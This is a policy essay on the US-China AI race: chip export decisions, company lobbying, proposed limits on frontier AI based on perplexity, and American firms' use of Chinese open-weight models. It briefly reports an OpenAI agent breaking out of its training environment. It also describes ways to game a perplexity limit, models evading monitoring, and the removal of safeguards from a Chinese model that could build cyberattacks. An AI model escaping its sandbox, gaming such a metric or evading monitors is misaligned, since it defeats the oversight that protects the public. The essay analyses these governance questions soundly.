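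American officials also disagree about how much good relations with Beijing should matter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and added, "I understand both sides of it," according to ABC News. Commerce issued the November rule, but according to its press release, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. The current trade truce with China runs until 10 January 2027, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chip controls among the unresolved disputes. An official whose main goal is to extend the truce might approve an H200 sale that would fail by every other measure.

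Amodei and Krishnan disagree mostly about facts, because Amodei argued from the White House's own goal of getting the world to use American AI. His objection would be much weaker if every H200 replaced two Huawei chips, and Krishnan would have little reason to approve the sale if Huawei still sold every chip it could make. People who want to delay frontier models also need to know how many chips Chinese laboratories smuggle or rent, and whether a shortage has made them postpone any training.

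Officials could collect some of these facts. A Senate bill would have the Commerce Department track AI chips after export, which would help measure smuggling. The bureau could also require each approved buyer to report its orders for Chinese chips before and after the H200s arrive. Before approving the next sale, the bureau could then see how many orders Huawei had lost, unless Beijing forbade its companies to answer.

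## Which questions belong to governments and which to companies

Nvidia and the US government both have to decide whether a Chinese company should get an H200 chip, but they use different criteria. Nvidia's managers ask whether the sale would earn more than another use of the same factory capacity. The Commerce Department has to ask what Americans would gain or lose, including those who own no Nvidia shares. The question "Are we winning?" is therefore ambiguous, because "we" can mean the company or the country.

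Once a government states the outcome it wants, officials can ask which public goals the market will not achieve without government action, and how much those goals are worth. A company asks how to beat its competitors. The closest competitors of most American AI companies are also American, so OpenAI, for example, can lose customers to Anthropic without the United States losing anything.

### Who gains, who pays and who can act

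Officials can sort questions by asking who gains from a decision, who loses from it and who is able to act. If the gains and losses fall on one company and it can act, officials can leave the decision to that company. If much of the gain or loss falls on other people, the company will tend to give it too little weight, and the government has a reason to step in. Ability to act matters too, because a single company can't resolve some questions on its own.

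| Question | Who gains | Who bears the cost | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to charge for a model | The company and its customers | The company, if it gets the price wrong | The company |
| Whether developers may train models on copyrighted books without paying | Developers | Writers and publishers | Congress and the courts |
| How well to guard a model against foreign spies | The company and the country | The company pays for the guards; the public may suffer from a theft | The company, with help from intelligence agencies |
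| How fast the most capable AI should advance | Developers, and anyone who benefits from what AI discovers | Everyone an accident could harm | Developers acting together; governments, by law and treaty |

By this test, pricing belongs to the company, copyright belongs to the government, and security belongs to both. A company has its own reasons to keep out thieves, but it would probably spend less on stopping a foreign intelligence service than the country would want.

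Suppose an American company could test a new model for an extra month, cutting the chance of a $10 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%. On average, this would prevent $50 million in damage. The delay would cost the company $200 million in profit, of which $180 million would go to American competitors and $20 million to Chinese ones. If the company expects to pay only a tenth of the damage from an accident, it would give up $200 million to save $5 million, so it will not run the tests. Leaving aside what customers lose by waiting, the country would give up $20 million to save $50 million, so the tests would be worthwhile for the country even if the company is right that it can't afford them.

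The government could require the extra month of every American developer, so that none would lose profit to another. But Chinese companies might gain more than before, since customers would have no newer American model to switch to. If the country lost more than $50 million per model that way, the rule would not be worth having. The Chinese threat can therefore be a good argument against a safety rule only if someone says how large the loss would be.

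### What companies have asked for in the name of the race

Companies have often presented their own questions as national ones. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* follows this practice from 2017 to 2026. The article is based largely on a forthcoming paper by its author, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and two others. They trace the AI race argument through advertisements, congressional hearings, lobbying campaigns and companies' submissions to government, and the article compares it with Chinese policy documents and interviews with China specialists.

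In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI reportedly told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official concluded that this was a sales pitch. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg testified before the Senate after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and warned that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. He had also prepared to argue that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies, according to his hearing notes, which *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes.

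OpenAI's 2025 submission on the White House's AI plan mentions China more than 30 times and brings it into every policy proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as a reason to build data centres faster, have government agencies use more AI and loosen copyright limits on training data. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told Transformer that this habit is an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Different bodies should decide on OpenAI's requests. Agencies can judge for themselves whether a chatbot helps their staff, but loosening copyright limits would move money from writers to developers, and Congress would have to decide whether that is fair regardless of competition with China.

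These cases are good evidence that companies have used one argument for many unrelated requests, but weaker evidence that the argument worked. Transformer does not explain how the researchers chose their cases or how often companies lobbied without mentioning China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024 while the contractors Palantir and Scale AI were urging it to spend more because of China, but military officials had their own reasons to want the money.

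Transformer also has a funder with views. It discloses that most of its money comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation focused on global catastrophic risks. The article still reports that Open Philanthropy funded RAND and CSET, whose researchers helped shape the Biden administration's race against China, and that the foundation has close links with Anthropic.

### The campaign against state AI laws

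In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill to make developers test powerful models for safety before releasing them. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website telling Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

In its March 2025 submission on the White House AI plan, OpenAI argued that state rules could weaken the economy and national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government. Google's submission that month asked for "federal pre-emption", meaning a national law that overrides state laws on frontier models. On 22 May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China, but Congress did not enact the moratorium.

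The American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran television and Facebook advertisements in 2025 about the race with China, and its head warned of a "patchwork" of state laws. That August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a fund that can spend without limit on elections) that raised more than $100 million. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) identifies Brockman as the PAC's biggest donor. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* repeated the company's objection to a "50-state patchwork" for most AI.

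The campaigners reasonably objected to a patchwork of state laws. A small company may struggle to follow fifty different laws, and a model's dangers do not stop at a state border. But these concerns are about which government should write the rules, and a single federal standard would address them. A moratorium with no federal standard raises a separate question, whether any government should write rules at all. It would save developers the cost of compliance but leave residents without whatever protection their states had planned. To show that competition with China justified a ten-year moratorium, supporters needed to estimate how many months state laws would delay American developers.

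### Giving up rules out of fear

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that the governments of both countries drop safety rules because each fears the other will pull ahead if it keeps them, and that both end up less secure. This policy would make sense only if a faster country would gain a lasting lead, safety rules slowed developers considerably, and the lead added more to national security than dropping the rules took away.

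Abiri rejects all three. On the first, Abiri cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months, though those figures are now old. On the second, Abiri argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability. Much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, and one review of that research found generally small effects on competitiveness. Pollution limits may be a poor guide to AI, where a few months' delay could matter more. On the third, Abiri gives the example of biological weapons. If governments drop requirements to screen orders for synthetic DNA, AI that helps people design pathogens becomes more dangerous to every country, including the one that built it.

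Abiri argues that a country that drops its safety rules harms itself even if its rival keeps them, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe, that country would benefit. If Abiri is right, Washington can keep its rules without waiting for a treaty. The argument is convincing for rules that barely slow developers, such as DNA screening. It is harder to apply to a rule that holds back the most capable models, because that rule is meant to slow developers.

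The argument's evidence from China is also weaker than its evidence from America. Abiri acknowledges that it is circumstantial, because Beijing does not publish its internal debates. In July 2023 Beijing softened its draft rules on generative AI, dropping the requirement that every service get a licence before launch and an unrealistic requirement for accuracy. It kept security assessments, algorithm registration and strict control of content. Even after these changes, China had more binding AI rules than the moratorium's supporters wanted for America.

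The US government has since moved the other way in one respect. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in letting a government centre test their models before release. Axios called this a sharp change from putting speed ahead of guardrails to beat China. Officials still wanted to beat China, so fear of a rival evidently does not rule out every safeguard.

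### Self-interested claims can be true

A company can profit from a claim that is also correct. American companies would gain from public spending on AI whether or not China was catching up, so officials cannot tell from their motives how close China is. Officials can use those motives to decide which claims to check first. Altman's 2017 claim was about a secret Chinese programme, which intelligence agencies were better placed to investigate than he was.

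Companies also disagree with one another. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and a trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed tightening them, while Anthropic wants them tighter. Both sides say their policy would help America win. Since each side's position suits its business, an official can't find the right policy by opposing whatever "industry" wants.

The leading developers do not simply want to escape regulation. By July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published a proposal for regulating frontier AI, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found them remarkably similar. OpenAI, roughly speaking, has asked for federal rules on the most capable models while trying to block state rules on everything else. This position may be sincere, but it also suits a company that would rather deal with one regulator.

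### A limit no company can set alone

How fast to advance AI is the clearest example of a question that companies cannot settle individually. A developer that slows down bears the full commercial cost, while everyone shares the safety benefit. That benefit may be small if its competitors carry on. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause.

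Developers have taken some steps on their own. In September one of OpenAI's agents broke out of its closed training environment. The company then paused work on its strongest models, which it says came "at a real competitive cost". According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are real sacrifices, but they are short, and each company set its own terms.

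On 30 November 2026 Altman and Brockman proposed common terms in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They look at AI through "commercial, national, and human" lenses, which is close to the distinction between a company's questions and a government's. They write that competition drives progress and gives people choice, and that countries have a growing stake in having the most capable systems, but they want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the first limit is to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

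Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist had put forward eight days earlier. To see what it measures, it helps to know that developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. In reinforcement learning, it practises tasks such as writing code, and the developer rewards good results. Perplexity describes only pretraining. Researchers show the model text it has not seen before and record the probability, *p*, that it gave to each word that actually came next. For *n* words,

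perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a model gave one word a probability of 1/2 and the next word 1/8. Their product is 1/16 and its square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing among four equally likely words. Better predictors have lower perplexity. Researchers often use its logarithm, called pretraining loss, which ranks models in the same order.

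In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict text, so developers could use a single score for prediction to compare their progress and set shared limits. He published OpenAI's scores, although he knew they would show competitors where the company stood. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) observes that this measure has stayed useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

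### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. He also wanted to prevent AI from improving itself without human oversight, and he found three drawbacks when he considered whether the yardstick would help do that.

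One problem with limiting pretraining loss is that it misses what models learn through reinforcement learning. According to figures cited in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but o1 scored 142.5 on a combined measure of ability and GPT-4o scored 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

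Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a crude example, in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite and it would satisfy any limit. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

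Third, a limit on pretraining would push developers to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. This is the most serious of the three points because the limit could increase the danger it was supposed to reduce.

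OpenAI's history supports Kaplan's point about what perplexity misses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the company's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so nearly all the progress came from later stages of training. A limit set just below GPT-4's perplexity in 2023 would have allowed most of what OpenAI released until late 2025. Perplexity has fallen quickly since GPT-5.3, so a limit would be much more restrictive now.

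Ivanov estimated how much a limit would slow progress in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months under a limit. His range is 35% to 75%, which corresponds to roughly 34 to 16 months. He is unsure that the result carries over to closed models. Developers who could no longer improve pretraining would presumably work harder on everything else, so these figures are best read as the most a limit could slow progress.

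Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining among the problems with his idea, so the two companies disagree less than one might expect of competitors. Kaplan wants developers to also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Larsen and colleagues would welcome even the simple limit, because developers could amend it later. They worry more that researchers would keep discovering better methods without using them. If someone stole those methods, or a company abandoned the limit, AI could advance a great deal in a short time.

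### What a government would have to add

The OpenAI proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that developers respect it, or what would happen to a developer that exceeded it. Altman and Brockman say that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. By the sorting test, they are right to leave that question to society, because much of the harm from a mistake would fall on people who own no part of any AI company. Legislators could turn Kaplan's aim into a requirement that inspectors can test. For example, they might forbid a developer from passing a limit until its monitors had caught a set share of the misbehaviour that outside testers had planted.

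Inspectors would need access that companies have little reason to give one another. Larsen and colleagues want an outside body to measure every developer's models on the same hidden text, and auditors to read the training methods and data. Even then, the scores would not be fully comparable, because developers divide text into pieces in different ways. The government centre that already tests unreleased models could do some of this work, but its testing depends on developers agreeing to take part.

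A limit also has to cover developers that would rather not join. At the White House on 29 September, companies including Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI accepted a safety accord with internal controls and independent audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Altman has suggested using perplexity to meet the accord's promise of common standards. But the accord is voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Washington was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Mink's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* reports that Pachocki had asked for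 something like that in September, when he called for mandatory standards enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies. Congress may also have to change competition law, since competitors who agree to hold back a product can be taken to court.

The public would need to be able to read the rules. In August the administration completed a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the government was not publishing the framework and that smaller developers were unhappy. Officials need the big companies' technical advice, but if only those companies see the rules, nobody else can tell whether a limit protects the public or keeps out new competitors.

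Finally, only governments can negotiate a limit with China. Part of such a limit would be easy to verify, because anyone can download an open-weight model and measure its perplexity, as Ivanov did. American officials could check many Chinese models this way if the developers also released the versions from before reinforcement learning. They could not check unreleased Chinese models, and Chinese officials would have the same problem with unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic.

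## What users need from AI

The people, firms and public offices that use AI mostly ask whether a system does the job, what it costs, how often it makes mistakes, who can see their data and whether anyone could cut off their access. Knowing which country leads in AI answers few of these questions. The leader's best model may cost too much for routine work, and a weaker one may do just as well. A limit on AI capabilities could one day protect everyone, but it would not help a benefits office choose a program to summarise applications this month.

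### One firm and two models

Suppose an American travel company wants AI to answer a million customer questions a year. It can use an American developer's closed model over the internet, or download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own machines. R. David Edelman told Brookings that a closed model is like going to a restaurant, while an open model is like getting the recipe. The closed model's developer runs it for the company but can raise prices or cut off access. If the company chooses the open model, it needs the computers and staff to run it.

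Edelman says companies have told him privately that they are uneasy about Chinese models but use them anyway, because they cost 5% as much as American ones and the work doesn't require AGI. If the American model costs the travel company $1 million a year, the Chinese one would cost $50,000 to run. Suppose the company also pays engineers $250,000 to maintain the Chinese model, and it leaves 20,000 more questions for staff to answer at $10 each. The total would be $500,000, half the cost of the American model. The two would cost the same if the Chinese model left staff 70,000 more questions than the American one.

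The American developer loses $1 million in sales. If serving this customer would have cost it $600,000, it loses $400,000 in profit. The country as a whole is $100,000 better off, because the travel company saves more than the developer loses.

| | What it gains if the firm picks the Chinese model | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| The travel company | $500,000 a year, and a model nobody can switch off | The developer's help with security and upgrades |
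| The American developer | Computing power it can sell to someone else | $400,000 in profit |
| The US government | A more efficient American firm | A sale that would have added to America's market share and helped pay for American research |

The lost sale does not justify a rule, since the developer would lose the same $400,000 if the company chose another American supplier, but harm to the company's customers might. Suppose the Chinese model has a hidden flaw that adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of a serious data breach. A breach would cost the company $20 million and its customers $150 million, so the flaw costs them an average of $20,000 and $150,000 a year, respectively. The company still saves $480,000 and has no reason to change its mind, but the country now loses $70,000 instead of gaining $100,000.

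A ban would avoid that loss. A compulsory security test would be better if it cost $50,000 and removed nine-tenths of the added risk, because the country would then gain $33,000. For a power company where a breach could cost $5 billion, a ban would be the better rule, because the risk remaining after the test would still cost an average of $500,000 a year.

### What the House chairmen found

Many American firms have made this choice. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, reported on an investigation into Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Their report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) attributes the spread of Chinese models to their cost, ease of customisation and near-frontier performance. In a July letter, covered in *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (House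 Select Committee on China, 2026), the chairmen had also cited firms' reluctance to rely on a few sellers of closed models. Both the report and Edelman's account mention price, although three companies are too few to show how common each reason is, and Edelman's account comes from private conversations.

According to the chairmen's figures in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads from the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the latest independent ranking the committees had reviewed, behind six Chinese ones. Airbnb's Qwen models handle about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.

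Airbnb runs those models on servers in the United States. The chairmen accept that this greatly reduces the risk of sending user data directly to China, IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports. But an earlier House investigation found that DeepSeek's own online service sent Americans' data to China, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. A firm that cares most about privacy might therefore prefer running a Chinese model on its own machines to using an American one that requires sending customers' messages to another company.

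Keeping data at home does not make a model reliable. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. A firm that tested such a model only on ordinary requests would miss the problem.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment. Small American phone companies bought that equipment despite official warnings, and Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove it. DoorDash's evidence only partly supports the comparison. The company had deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It thought that replacing one of them, which was built into a larger system, could take six months, but that it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen's claim that models are harder to trace than radio equipment is better supported, since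 a firm can adapt a model, rename it and sell it inside another product.

A firm that has downloaded a model may not get the next version on the same terms. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026) said in July that Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. A month later, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) noted that open releases had continued and that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance openness against control. A firm that uses a model to answer routine questions could probably keep an old one for years, but a software company would soon want a newer one.

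### Rules that would help users

One of the chairmen's 12 recommendations is an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers could not ask sensible questions about the Chinese model underneath Composer 2 until an independent developer identified it. Such a list would help buyers whichever country a model came from.

The chairmen would also keep Chinese models out of high-risk work in critical infrastructure, which makes sense for the same reason as a ban at the imaginary power company. Their proposed ban on using the models in federal contract work would allow narrow exceptions, but it is harder to justify because a contractor might use a model for something harmless. In Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), cyber security expert Mark Montgomery argues for stricter rules, saying that firms will "as always, ignore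 security and safety issues" to cut their initial costs. Chinese experts warned in Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) that curbs would raise costs for American companies and consumers. That warning suits Beijing, but it is true for the travel company, which would pay $500,000 more a year under a ban.

The most useful recommendation for the travel company is an American effort to build better open-weight models. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees asked whether American strategy spares firms from choosing between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. A cheap American model that firms could download would satisfy both the travel company and the chairmen, though the developer of the closed American model would still lose the sale.

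Restricting American firms' use of Chinese models, such as Airbnb's use of Qwen, would do nothing about one of the gravest dangers the chairmen describe, because criminals could still download the models. In September an American developer reported that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks by itself. The chairmen put the cost of removing most of its safeguards at about $4,400. The model then refused only 3% to 6% of requests, down from roughly 95%.

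### Neighbours of the data centres

Some people bear the burdens of AI without having chosen any AI product, because they live near the data centres that run it. On 3 November 2026, local voters decided 41 ballot measures on data centres in 10 states, and voted for limits or against development in 40 of them. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) lists five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums among the measures that passed. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments.

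Trapnell (2026) explains in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* that residents worry about data centres' water and electricity use, loss of land and cooling noise, though the centres can also bring jobs and property tax. In *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Mahoney (2026) emphasises anger over utility bills and pollution, and a fight that Black environmental organisers have waged for years.

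The votes do not measure those costs, and nine of the 40 were non-binding. Campaigners may also have put measures on the ballot mainly where opposition was already strong. But in an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, so the opposition there extends well beyond a few towns.

The claim that America must beat China does not help a town work out how much to ask for from a data centre's owner. Suppose the data centre adds $15 a month to the electricity bills of 20,000 households, or $3.6 million a year, and pays the town $3 million a year in tax. Residents are $600,000 a year worse off. If the owner expects a profit of $20 million, it can cover that loss and still build. If it cannot afford to, but the country needs the data centre for defence, taxpayers elsewhere should help to pay.

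Some places voted for conditions of this kind. Perry, Ohio, will require developers of very large data centres to give the community financial guarantees if they want certain tax incentives. According to Bonatesta, voters in Grove City, also in Ohio, must now approve any development that would cover more than 50 acres, draw over 20 megawatts of power, or use over half a million gallons of water a day.

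### New Jersey's assistant

In July 2024 New Jersey gave its employees a chatbot, the NJ AI Assistant. The state built the website and chat interface itself and used OpenAI's GPT-4 through Microsoft. Dave Cole, then the state's chief innovation officer, said in Route Fifty's *How New Jersey’s AI assistant saves the state time and money* (2025) that it cost about $1 per user a month, compared with $20 or more for a commercial plan. For 14,000 users the difference is about $3.2 million a year, though the state saved that much only if it would otherwise have bought plans for them all.

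The state has since rebuilt the assistant after surveying hundreds of users. The new version shows its reasoning so employees can look for mistakes, and it keeps data on the state's network, according to StateScoop's *New Jersey releases upgraded AI assistant for state employees*. The state's notice to staff, *NJ AI Assistant upgrade is now live!*, warns that the state saves their chats and may have to release them to the public under its open records law.

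The New Jersey Innovation Authority reports that more than 20,000 employees had entered 1.3 million prompts by June 2026. That is about 65 each over up to two years, so many of them evidently use the assistant only occasionally. The number of users is weak evidence of whether residents get better service.

In 2025, the New Jersey Governor's Office celebrated the state's place among the three that the non-profit Code for America rated "Advanced" in AI readiness (*New Jersey Named National Leader in AI Innovation in New Report*). Amanda Renteria, who runs Code for America, has since argued in Route Fifty's *Who wins the AI race is the wrong question* that people should ask who benefits from AI. Renteria wants governments to measure whether a tool reduces waiting times, errors, abandoned applications and needless paperwork.

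New Jersey has some results of this kind, but most come from projects other than the assistant. The state told StateScoop in 2024 that residents replied 35% faster to labour department emails that officials had rewritten with AI. The New Jersey Office of Innovation's *2025 Impact Report* (2025) says AI helped the state's data scientists find about 100,000 more children a year who were eligible for $120 each in summer grocery benefits. On the phone line for disability and family leave insurance, the share of callers who gave up fell from 34% to under 2%, mainly because the state modernised its call centres. The state could measure the assistant's own effect, without data from Pennsylvania, by giving new features to some benefits offices a few months before others and comparing their errors and waiting times.

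### Why users might still care who leads

Users have a stake in the national contest. In September and October 2026, attackers breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House chairmen cite public reports that the attackers used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. The banks' customers, who had not chosen that model, would be safer if the most capable developers held back dangerous models until banks had repaired their software. An American lead helps if American developers use it to do that.

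A lead also affects prices. The chairmen say Chinese developers are relying on state support to sustain heavy losses while they win customers. If those developers drove out their competitors, they could charge more. For now, the travel company gets a good price because several developers in both countries want its business, and it would have reason to worry if either country's developers won outright.

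Developers also build their own rules into their products. The chairmen told Airbnb that Chinese models "manipulate what they say and suppress what they do not", according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*. This matters far more to a pupil asking about Taiwan than to a customer asking for a refund. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) reports that China also wants to set the rules for how people use AI, and those rules could affect people who never use a Chinese model.

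Europeans have reason to worry whichever country leads. They fear that Washington could withhold American technology, and Edelman says they are also wary of depending on Chinese infrastructure again because it may carry security risks they cannot detect. A European hospital can prepare for either problem by estimating how long it would take to replace each model it uses, as DoorDash did. If replacing a system its doctors need every day would take six months, the hospital should have a second one ready.
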